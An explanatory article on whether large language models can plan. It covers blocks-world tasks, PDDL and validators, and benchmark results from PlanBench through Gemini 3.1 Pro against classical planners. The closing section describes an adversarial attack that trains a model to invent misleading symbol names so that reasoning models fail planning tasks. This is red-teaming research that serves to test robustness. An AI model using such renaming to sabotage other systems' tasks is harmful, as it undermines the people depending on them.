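# Planning in Large Language Models: Why It Lagged and Whether It Separates Toy Agents from Productive Ones

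## What planning is and how it is tested in language models

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out, before acting, which actions will achieve a goal. Researchers have built planning programs since the field began, and most are specialized programs that take a formal description of a problem and search for a solution. Developers train a large language model, by contrast, on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The trained model can then write essays, answer questions and produce working code. Whether it can also plan has been disputed since the early 2020s. The dispute has spread well beyond planning specialists because companies now run language models as agents that book travel, repair software or carry out research over many steps, and such work seems to need planning.

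Some of the disagreement is about what "plan" means. People use the word for an intention, a timetable or a list of things to remember. Planning researchers use it more narrowly, for a sequence of actions that turns a given starting state into one that meets a goal.

### The parts of a planning task

A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An action moves the world from one state to another. Its precondition is the set of facts that must hold before it can be taken, and its effect is the set of facts it makes true or false. A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. *Planning with Certainty*, a chapter of an AI textbook, illustrates these terms with a delivery robot called Rob. The precondition for picking up coffee is that Rob is at the coffee shop and not already carrying coffee. The effect is that Rob has coffee, and nothing else changes.

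*A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a planning problem as a tuple (S, A, T, s_init, G). S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, s_init is the starting state, and G is the set of states that meet the goal. T is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ such that s₀ = s_init, each sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ), and the last state sₙ belongs to G.

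That definition assumes that each action has exactly one outcome, that nothing except the actions changes the world, and that the planner knows the full starting state. Problems that meet these assumptions are called classical planning problems. Many tasks don't meet them. Aghzal and colleagues class web navigation as only partially observable, since an agent sees one page and not the whole site, and they mention text adventure games in which the command "go down" works only 75% of the time. Much of the research on language models nonetheless uses classical tasks, because a program can check whether an answer is right.

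### Three blocks on a table

The best-known classical tasks come from the blocks world, which consists of a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. A block is "clear" if nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. The hand can perform four actions.

| Action | Precondition | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table and clear; hand empty | hand holds x | x on the table; x clear; hand empty |
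| Put down x | hand holds x | x on the table; x clear; hand empty | hand holds x |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y and clear; hand empty | hand holds x; y clear | x on y; x clear; hand empty |
| Stack x on y | hand holds x; y clear | x on y; x clear; hand empty | hand holds x; y clear |

Suppose that block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Six actions do it:

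1. Unstack C from A. The hand now holds C, and A is clear.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No shorter plan exists. A and B both have to move, and C has to come off A before A can move. Each of these three moves takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down.

A natural approach is to split the goal into its two halves and achieve one after the other, but this wastes actions here. *BLOCKS WORLD*, a set of teaching notes from Cardiff University, works through the method. Starting with "A on B", the hand unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. That takes four actions, but A is now on top of B, which still has to go onto C. The hand must take A off again, put it down, move B onto C, and then put A back on B, for a total of ten actions. Four of them, the first placing of A and its removal, were wasted. Starting with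 "B on C" also fails, because the hand puts B on C while C is still on A. This leaves A at the bottom of a tower of three, and B has to come off again before the hand can reach A.

The two subgoals interact because stacking A on B makes "B is clear" false, and "B is clear" is a precondition of picking B up. Whoever makes the plan has to see this conflict before choosing the first block to place. Textbooks call this arrangement the Sussman anomaly, after Sussman, whose *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973) presented HACKER, a program that stored procedures for known types of problems and wrote new ones when none fitted. Planners of that period that handled subgoals strictly one at a time ran into this conflict.

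### Writing the task down and checking the answer

Planning researchers share a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language or PDDL. A task in PDDL comes in two files. The domain file defines the kinds of facts and the available actions, and the task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. In PDDL the last action of the table above looks like this:

```
(:action stack
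  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The question marks introduce variables, which stand for any block. Replacing ?x with A and ?y with B gives the final step of the plan. The goal in the task file is `(and (on A B) (on B C))`.

Given both files, a program can check any proposed plan. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a validator of the same name. It was first built to check the several thousand plans that entrants produced for one of the International Planning Competitions, the field's regular contests between planning programs. To check a simple plan, the validator starts from the initial state and takes the first action. If any of the action's preconditions is missing from the current state, it rejects the plan. Otherwise it removes the facts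 the action makes false, adds those it makes true, and goes on to the next action. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds.

A plan can therefore fail in two ways. If it leaves out "put down C", it fails at "pick up B" because the hand is still full. If it stops after the fourth action, every step works but A is not on B. The ten-action route passes because it reaches the goal, though inefficiently.

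Validators can make mistakes. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL accepted some faulty plans and crashed on some correct ones. They wrote a replacement and proved it correct with a theorem prover. Even so, an external validator removes human opinion from the grading, which is important for language models because their wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones.

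To test a language model, researchers give it the task in a prompt, extract the list of actions from its reply and pass that list to the validator. Prompts differ in ways that affect how a score should be interpreted. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a widely used set of such tests, describes the blocks in ordinary English and includes a solved example from the same domain, whose pattern the model can copy. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) supplies the raw PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains, which show little more than the format of an answer.

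### The same task with the meaning taken out

Blocks are also familiar objects, so a model that has read thousands of descriptions of stacking things, and perhaps the Sussman anomaly with its solution, might produce the correct six-line plan from memory. Researchers usually guard against this with obfuscation, replacing the meaningful names in a task with misleading words or random strings while keeping the logic the same.

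In the version that Valmeekam and colleagues call Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A block on the table is a "planet", a clear block is a "province", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. At the start of the three-block problem, a and b are planets, b and c are provinces, c craves a, and there is harmony. The goal is for a to crave b and b to crave c. The plan is to feast c from a, succumb c, attack b, overcome b from c, attack a, and overcome a from b.

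This is the earlier plan, step for step. The renaming would not affect a program that works only from the stated preconditions and effects, but it would almost certainly affect a person, who would probably use pencil and paper. A lower score on obfuscated tasks is therefore evidence that a model relies on the meanings of words, but it does not by itself prove that the model cannot plan. A high score does not entirely rule out memory either, since renaming leaves the structure of the task unchanged and a model could in principle recognise the task from that alone.

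### Planners, models and scores

Researchers measure language models against classical planners, programs that find plans by searching through the states that a formal description allows. Three blocks can stand on a table in only 13 ways, few enough to try them all. Ten blocks can stand in about 59 million ways, so a planner for larger tasks needs to estimate which states are closer to the goal. One common method is to solve an easier version of the problem in which actions never make anything false. In that version of the three-block task, the hand stays "empty" whatever it holds, and B stays "clear" even with A on top. Five actions are then enough because the planner doesn't need to put C down. The real task needs six, so the estimate is slightly low, but it takes little computation and helps guide the search toward the goal.

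A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models guarantee neither, and therefore check every model-generated plan with VAL before counting it. Language models do have an advantage in the input they accept. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) contrasts the more flexible task descriptions they allow with the formal descriptions of actions, objects and goals that planners rely on. A classical planner can't start until someone writes the PDDL, whereas a model can take a request in plain English.

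Developers train some language models, called reasoning models, to write out long working before they answer. On the blocks task, such a model might first place A on B, get stuck because a block it needs is covered, and go back to try another order, all before writing the six lines that the validator checks. A model without this training usually answers more directly, and any clash between subgoals that it has not resolved by then ends up in the plan.

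Tests also differ in which plans they accept. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, so the ten-action route scores as well as the six-action one, while optimal planning requires the shortest or lowest-cost plan, here the six-action route. Satisficing tests usually measure coverage, the number of tasks for which a program produces a valid plan within the limits set. Coverage is easy to compare across programs, but it counts a plan with one wrong step the same as gibberish. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* raises this objection to all-or-nothing marking. *PlanGenLLMs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews language-model planners under six criteria, including the ability to find a valid plan, efficiency and plan quality.

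### Knowing about plans, making them and carrying them out

Much of what passes for planning in language models is only knowledge of the domain. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this knowledge, such as which actions exist and what people usually do, from the ability to assemble it into a plan that accounts for how the actions interact. A planner needs both. The paper's example of knowledge alone is the "wedding plan". A model asked how to organise a wedding will sensibly list a venue, a caterer, invitations and a photographer, but the list does not settle whether the venue deposit leaves enough money for the caterer, or whether the invitations must go out before anyone has confirmed the date. With the blocks, the equivalent would be the advice to clear the bottom block and build upwards, which is good advice but too general for a validator to check.

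The textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2025) distinguishes planning what to do from acting, which includes choosing and timing the steps, monitoring them and reacting to events. If the hand drops B on the way to C, the execution has failed even though the plan was correct. Somewhat confusingly, researchers call a plan "executable" when each step's preconditions hold when its turn comes, but an executable plan can still be carried out incorrectly.

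Language models act mostly as agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action or a tool, receives the result, and chooses again. An agent repairing a program might open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message, and change another line. The software around the model, including the loop, prompts, tools, and memory, is called the scaffold. An agent can work this way without a plan. In the blocks world, where the hand can reverse every action, it could reach the goal by trying things and undoing them, and an observer who saw only the finished tower could not tell whether it had planned. Trial and error is riskier when actions are harder to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a customer's records.

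Some scaffolds add an explicit planning step, in which the agent writes a plan or to-do list separately from choosing its next action. *FARS* (2026), a system for automated research, turns an accepted proposal into an ordered list of experiments before a later stage runs any of them. An automatic check covers the list's format, required fields and ordering constraints. This verifies much less than VAL does, because no program can prove in advance that a set of experiments will answer a scientific question. *DRBench* (2025), a test of research agents on business questions, includes an agent that can be set to write a detailed research plan, simply break the question into 4 to 10 smaller ones, or act without a plan. Comparing these settings makes it possible to measure how much the written plan contributes.

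### What it means to say that planning lags

When people say that planning in language models "lags", they may be comparing it with any of at least three things, so critics and defenders often argue about different claims.

The claim that planning lagged may compare it with the model's own skill at other tasks. A model that can explain the Sussman anomaly clearly, or write a program that solves it, but gives an invalid plan when asked for one, has uneven abilities. This unevenness is probably what surprised people first. It is also the hardest kind of lag to measure, because there is no common scale for comparing an essay with a plan.

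Language models can also be compared with classical planners. This comparison is easy to control because both can attempt the same PDDL tasks under the same validator. The result still depends on which domains are chosen, how large the tasks are and whether plans must be optimal, and it has little bearing on tasks that have not been written in PDDL.

Lagging behind people is different from lagging behind classical planners. Michela Milano of the University of Bologna, in an endorsement of the textbook by Ghallab and colleagues, wrote that machines had not yet reached human-level proficiency in planning and acting. People are poor at some things that classical planners do easily, such as rearranging hundreds of blocks without a mistake, but quite good at running a building site or a family holiday, where the goal is vague and the facts keep changing. A model could catch up with classical planners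 on formal tasks and remain well behind a competent site manager, or the reverse, so evidence that it lags behind one does not by itself show that it lags behind the other.

### Five views

Kambhampati and colleagues hold that language models cannot plan by themselves, but are useful in planning as sources of ideas for an external checker to test. Corrêa and colleagues represent the opposing view that the planning failures were limited to earlier models, and that models gain the ability to plan through scale and training in reasoning. A third view is that models plan poorly because they generate step by step, favouring whatever looks good next without lookahead, which means judging an action by simulating what would follow from it. A fourth is that models often make adequate plans but fail to carry them out over a long series of steps. A fifth is that planning separates toy agents from productive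 ones.

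## The case that language models cannot plan on their own

The main case that language models cannot plan on their own comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his students and colleagues. They began by testing GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in the summer of 2022 and have kept testing new models since. Their case combines an argument about how language models work with experimental results.

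### The argument

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it produces, but some planning problems need far more computation than others because the planner must search through many more states. In their 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that a system that takes constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. A program can confirm a theorem that does follow, but may run forever on one that doesn't. A language model answers as quickly as it would any other yes-or-no question, so it can't have worked the answer out.

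If the model doesn't search for correct plans, it must get them another way, which Kambhampati (2024) calls "approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text, and the result may blend several remembered plans or match none of them. Kambhampati compares this to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round, which may once have revealed how they think but now mostly reveals who has studied lists of interview questions.

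Retrieval would also explain why a model can know about planning yet fail to assemble a valid plan. Kambhampati and colleagues say that papers reporting successful planning often used tasks in which no subgoals clash, or let a person resolve the clashes by prompting the model repeatedly. A person who keeps saying "try again" until the plan is right is doing the checking for the model. Kambhampati and colleagues liken this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the people watching.

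The argument also applies to self-criticism. Many researchers expected models to improve their plans by reviewing them, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a problem's difficulty makes no difference to a system that retrieves its answers. Such a system would retrieve its criticisms too, and there is no reason to expect them to be right unless its training data included corrections.

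### PlanBench and the 12% figure

The group's benchmark, PlanBench, has about 26,250 prompts, set either in the blocks world or in Logistics, a domain where trucks move packages within cities and airplanes move them between cities. Two of its eight kinds of test ask for a plan, and the other six ask for related skills. Valmeekam and colleagues reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, produced a valid plan for 34.3% of blocks tasks. It did better at recognising a familiar problem whose goals appeared in a new order (76.8%). But it correctly predicted the state that a given series of actions would produce only 31.8% of the time. That task needs no search, and the prompt spells out the rules, so GPT-4 had trouble not only with combining subgoals but often with keeping track of where the blocks were.

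The group's most quoted number, that about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid on average, comes from a companion study by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023). *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* tested GPT-4 on 600 tasks with three to five blocks, 200 Logistics tasks and two obfuscated versions of the blocks tasks, and checked the answers with VAL. GPT-4's eight scores on English prompts, with and without a solved example, do average 12%, but they range from 35% on ordinary blocks tasks to zero, and half of them come from obfuscated tasks. The researchers also gave 50 people one ordinary blocks task each. Of these people, 39 found a valid plan, including 35 who found a shortest one. GPT-4 was therefore well behind people on the ordinary task, though by less than the 12% average suggests.

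The group later ran the same tasks on newer models. The table gives the number of valid plans out of 600. The deceptive names come from Mystery Blocksworld.

| Model | Plain names, one example | Deceptive names, one example | Plain names, no example | Deceptive names, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 | 210 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 5 | 213 | 0 |
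| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 8 | 356 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 19 | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 284 | 21 | 376 | 5 |

Scores on plain names rose substantially between 2022 and 2024, while scores on deceptive names stayed close to zero. Claude 3 Opus easily beat GPT-4 on plain names but did worse on deceptive ones. GPT-4 was not reliably better at tasks with shorter solutions, which also fits the retrieval account, because those tasks should be easier for a system that searches.

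Other results fit the group's account less well. The researchers rescored GPT-4's blocks plans under more forgiving rules. One version ignored everything that actions make false, so subgoals could no longer interfere with each other, and another ignored preconditions. More plans passed, as expected from that account, but about 39% still failed when both rules were relaxed. Under those conditions, a plan succeeds if each missing part of the goal is produced by an action anywhere in the plan. A failed plan therefore lacks a needed action, such as "stack A on B", which is a more basic mistake than overlooking a conflict between subgoals.

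The researchers also trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved blocks tasks, a procedure called fine-tuning. Its score rose from 6 to 122 out of 600, which they described as a limited effect. *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, was more positive and reported that fine-tuning on optimal plans improves planning. Kambhampati had already responded to this kind of result, writing that fine-tuning only turns planning into retrieval by putting more plans into memory. He may be right about particular cases, but his claim is hard to refute if every failure counts as inability and every success as memorisation. A fairer test would use tasks that the training could not have covered.

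### What a drop under obfuscation proves

The group attempted such a test with obfuscation, which replaces the names in a planning problem with deceptive words or random strings. Drew McDermott introduced the technique to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that planners worked from the stated rules in any domain. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 34.3% with the original names, 4.3% with deceptive names and 2% with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues took this drop as strong evidence of pattern matching.

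However, people also rely on meaning. The human volunteers saw only ordinary block names, so the study has no human score to compare with GPT-4's 4.3%.

A person might write out a key to the names and translate the problem back into blocks. The group gave GPT-4 the key in the prompt, and it still solved only 10%. This is better evidence than the drop itself, because GPT-4 could translate well and could solve a third of the plain tasks, yet it could not combine the two skills. However, an example that showed GPT-4 how to write out the state after each action raised its score on deceptive names from 26 to 54 out of 600, while its score on the plain tasks barely moved (206 to 214). Some of its trouble with strange names was apparently in keeping track of the state.

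The drop therefore shows that GPT-4 could not reliably plan from the rules alone. It doesn't show that GPT-4 had memorised its correct plans for ordinary blocks, since familiar words could also have helped it reason. The score on the renamed tasks is more informative than the size of the drop, because a model that solves many of them cannot be getting its plans from the everyday meanings of the words.

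### Models as their own critics

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, tested self-criticism on graph colouring, the task of colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. A few lines of code can check an answer, though the task isn't planning. GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 small networks when it answered once. The researchers then had it check each answer and try again whenever it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds, and it solved only one of the 100.

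GPT-4 had produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 cases, but as a checker it recognised none of them. It usually claimed, wrongly, that two points were linked and had the same colour. When the researchers gave it 100 correct colourings, it accepted two. With an external checker instead, the score rose to nearly 40%, whether the checker listed every error or only reported that the answer was wrong. GPT-4 did equally well when it guessed 15 times and the checker picked out any correct guess.

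*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the experiment to blocks and to the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The first four result columns show the percentage of 100 tasks solved. The last shows the share of correct answers that GPT-4 rejected in a separate test of how well it checks answers.

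| Task | One answer | Self-criticism | External checker names first error | 15 guesses, external checker picks | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 95.8% |
| Blocks, plain names | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 15.5% |
| Blocks, deceptive names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 97.1% |

The external checker led to higher scores than self-criticism on every task. But self-criticism still raised the score from 40% to 55% on plain blocks, the one ordinary planning task in the study, so that row doesn't support the claim that self-criticism is useless. The content of the feedback also mattered on this task. The score was 60% when the external checker returned only "wrong" and 87% when it named the first error. The last column suggests that the effect of self-criticism varied with how well GPT-4 judged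 answers. Self-criticism did the most damage where GPT-4 rejected almost every correct answer, and it helped where GPT-4 was a passable judge. Even on plain blocks, GPT-4 approved 64 of 345 faulty plans, so its approval wasn't reliable. How well a model checks its own plans evidently depends on the model and the task, and the general argument about retrieval doesn't predict where it will succeed.

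### The test of o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had run it on their group's tests, and they reported the results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), where "LRM" stands for large reasoning model. With no example in the prompt, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain blocks tasks, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. It also solved 52.8% of the blocks tasks with deceptive names, on which no earlier model had reached 5%.

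The deceptive names had been public for two years, so o1-preview might have seen them in training. The researchers therefore made a new version that used random strings as names, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of the problems. They also changed the prompts from English to PDDL, so the lower score may not be due to the names alone. Still, 224 valid plans under newly invented names are hard to explain as recall of familiar wording.

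Larger problems were much harder for it. On 110 plain tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, each needing at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had limited how much reasoning the preview could produce, which may have lowered its score.

They also made 100 tasks unsolvable by adding an impossible condition to the goal. The model identified 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan with no explanation for 19, and gave a full plan that could not work for the other 54. With random strings, it also called 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible.

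Running o1-preview on 100 tasks cost $42.12, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, and o1-preview took about 40 seconds on a plain task. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 tasks on a personal computer in an average of 0.265 seconds each, at almost no cost. Fast Downward is therefore the better tool for stacking blocks, but its speed and price have little bearing on whether o1-preview can plan. It matters more that o1-preview's plans are not guaranteed to be correct. Even at 97.8% accuracy, it got 13 tasks wrong, and someone without a checker could not have told which.

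In response, Valmeekam and colleagues still called the earlier models approximate retrievers, but wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner". From then on, they applied the retrieval claim only to models without such training.

### Written working and the constant-time argument

The o1-preview results also challenge the argument from constant time. A model that answers directly writes about the same number of tokens for any six-step plan, however hard the plan was to find. A model that writes out its working first can write more for a harder problem, so its total computation is no longer fixed. It can also build on what it has written, such as a note that the hand holds C and A is clear. *State over Tokens*, a December 2025 paper, describes the written tokens as carrying a computation's state from one step to the next, since each step otherwise starts afresh.

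Kambhampati and colleagues answer this objection in a footnote by saying that step-by-step prompts or training change the nature of the original prompt or training. This is a fair reply when a person writes the steps into the prompt, because part of the method comes from that person. It is weaker against o1-preview, which generated its own steps without an example. OpenAI kept the design secret, and the group speculated that it might involve extra machinery for selecting lines of reasoning. But the group describes DeepSeek's R1, an open reasoning model released in 2025, as a language model with further training. Such a model still produces one token at a time, so the constant-time argument ought to apply to it as well. The argument shows only that no model can solve arbitrarily hard problems in an answer of fixed length. The theorem example also sets too high a standard, since no program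 can settle every question of that kind.

The group's later experiments examined whether a model that has time to search actually does so. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training data included the step-by-step working of A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the square with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. Because A* follows fixed rules, a program can check every step a model writes.

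The models often reached a correct path after invalid working. The researchers then trained other models on mazes paired with the working from different mazes. These models did about as well as those trained on correct working, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The length of the working was also a poor guide to a maze's difficulty. On a grid with no walls, which A* would solve with little computation, a model trained on complicated mazes often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

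This is good evidence that text that looks like a search can improve answers even when it isn't one. But the models had only half a billion parameters and were trained only on mazes, so the result may not carry over to large models. It also does not rule out that some models plan ahead internally. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports mixed evidence. Earlier work had found that Claude planned backwards from a rhyme, but Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvised on the same task. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that models' internal states carried useful information about the next two reasoning steps, but seldom about the whole route. Even this limited foresight is more than one would expect from word-by-word retrieval.

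### The group's position in 2026

Kambhampati and colleagues set out their current view in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They credit models that write out their working at length with leading recent advances in planning and problem solving. They accept that the working improves answers, but deny that readers can treat it as an account of how the model reached them.

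One reason for their concern is a study in which they gave people a model's answers with or without its working. People who saw the working, or a summary of it, placed more trust in both correct and incorrect answers. They also point out that R1's answers became less accurate when DeepSeek trained it on tidy English examples to make its working more readable.

As a speculative alternative, they suggest that the working acts as a useful addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text PA that makes a correct solution more likely:

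P(model solves T given T + PA) > P(model solves T given T alone)

Training would then teach the model to find a suitable PA for each task, and the PA need not make sense to a person. Some researchers reject the distinction between real and apparent reasoning altogether, as the title of *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) shows.

The group also has an explanation for why reasoning models improved. During training, the model attempts many problems, an outside program checks the answers, and the developers adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this as compiling the checker's signal into the model. This explanation keeps a role for the external checker they have always recommended, but it changes what "on its own" means. A trained model that produces a valid plan with no checker running has planned on its own, even if it learned to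 do so from a checker's feedback.

The group's advice about trust has changed much less. A user who needs a correct plan should have a person or a program check the plan itself, however persuasive the model's written reasoning is. For agents, Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish this reasoning from tool calls. The receiving program must be able to process a tool call, and the call commits the agent to an action in the outside world that the agent may not be able to undo.

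## The case that planning comes with scale and reasoning training

o1-preview solved fewer than a quarter of the plain blocks tasks that needed at least 20 steps, so it was unclear whether reasoning models could solve tasks as large as those classical planners handle. Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on much larger tasks, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved more of them than any of the planners they ran. They conclude that the question of whether language models can plan is close to settled.

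### The contest with classical planners

The researchers generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some domains are puzzles, such as Blocksworld and Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them back. Others are closer to logistics. An elevator takes passengers to their floors (Miconic), vehicles deliver packages (Transport), and planetary rovers collect samples and send back data (Rovers). In the other three, robots paint a floor in a set pattern (Floortile), someone makes and serves sandwiches to children with allergies (Childsnack), and a worker collects spanners on the way to a gate and tightens nuts there (Spanner).

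Task sizes followed those of the competition. The Blocksworld tasks had between 5 and 477 blocks, and the longest plan a classical planner found for any of them had 1,194 steps. PlanBench tasks, by comparison, have at most 5 blocks and plans of at most 16 steps.

Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it could not write a search program and run it. A plan counted if VAL accepted it. The comparison planners were LAMA, which earlier studies of language models often used as a baseline, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

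The table gives the number of tasks solved. "Random names" marks the obfuscated versions, which are no harder for the planners.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
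| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (360) | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more of the 360 tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu, but it is safer to call them about equal. With one attempt per task, a second run might reverse the order. The results with random names give some idea of how much scores vary by chance. Removing the meaning from names should not make a task easier, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner tasks.

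Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu solved similar numbers of tasks overall, but their results differed by domain. Gemini solved 45 more tasks in Blocksworld, Childsnack, Floortile and Spanner, and 34 fewer in the other four domains, including about half as many in Rovers. A different choice of domains could therefore have given either one a clear lead. The three classical planners also have different strengths, and someone who knew in advance which to use in each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini.

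Spanner shows how a domain can be hard for planners and easy for a language model. Each spanner breaks after one use, and the worker cannot walk back for another. LAMA's search relies partly on an estimate that ignores whatever actions make false, so one spanner seems enough for every nut and the estimate doesn't guide the search to pick up the rest. A reader of the rules can see that the worker should take every spanner on the way. The three strongest models each solved all 45 tasks, while LAMA solved 15. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models did best in domains like this one, where the same pattern of actions repeats.

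Repetition also helps explain the longest plans. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps in Miconic. An elevator can serve its passengers one after another in any order, so a long Miconic plan may need little foresight. It still requires accuracy, because VAL rejects any plan with an impossible step.

The planners used far less computing power than the language models. They ran on one processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, the one model in the study whose size is public, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Scorpion Maidu might have solved more tasks with some of that hardware, although the number of states in these domains grows so quickly with task size that extra memory would only let it solve slightly larger tasks.

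### Might the models have seen these domains before?

The tasks were new, so no model could have memorised their solutions. But the domains are old, and the web has PDDL files, solved examples and lecture notes for many of them. A model might recognise Blocksworld and apply a method from its training data, which is a weaker ability than working out a plan from unfamiliar rules.

Random names were meant to remove that advantage, but they did so only partly. Corrêa and colleagues found, from the reasoning Gemini 3.1 Pro writes before it answers, that the model often identified a disguised domain from its structure. For instance, it recognized Sokoban from rules about a grid and pushed objects. It identified the domain consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never in Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

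Disguising the tasks led to a net loss of seven for Gemini both in the four domains it recognised, where its total fell from 104 to 97, and in those it didn't, where it fell from 141 to 134. If recognition explained its high score on disguised tasks, the score should have held up in the first group and collapsed in the second. Results within the first group varied a good deal, as Gemini lost seven tasks in Floortile and gained four in Transport, but nothing in them suggests that naming the domain kept the score up.

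This is the best available answer to the contamination objection, but it is incomplete. Kambhampati's group has argued that a model's written reasoning need not describe how it reached its answer. If so, Gemini could have used a familiar structure without naming it. All eight domains were also public before the model was trained, so testing it on domains invented afterwards would be stronger evidence than renaming existing ones.

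The objection is stronger for the other models. GPT-5 lost 30 of its 73 solved tasks (41%) in the four domains that Gemini recognised, and 23 of 132 (17%) in the rest. DeepSeek-R1 lost 38 of 50 (76%) and 26 of 107 (24%). Both models lost a larger share in the group that includes the famous puzzles, which would be expected if familiar names had been prompting familiar methods. Another possible explanation is that puzzles such as Sokoban require more care at each step, and meaningless names make careful work harder.

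Random strings are also fairly neutral replacements for ordinary names. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) searched for the most harmful replacements. They trained a small language model by trial and error to propose new names, rewarding it when a DeepSeek reasoning model failed the renamed task. A classical solver confirmed that every renamed task still had a solution. On Blocksworld, an updated DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of tasks with ordinary names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the names chosen to mislead. On a much simpler task, fetching a key and unlocking a door, its success rate fell from 83% to 14%. The misleading names also hurt the performance of OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not used to choose them.

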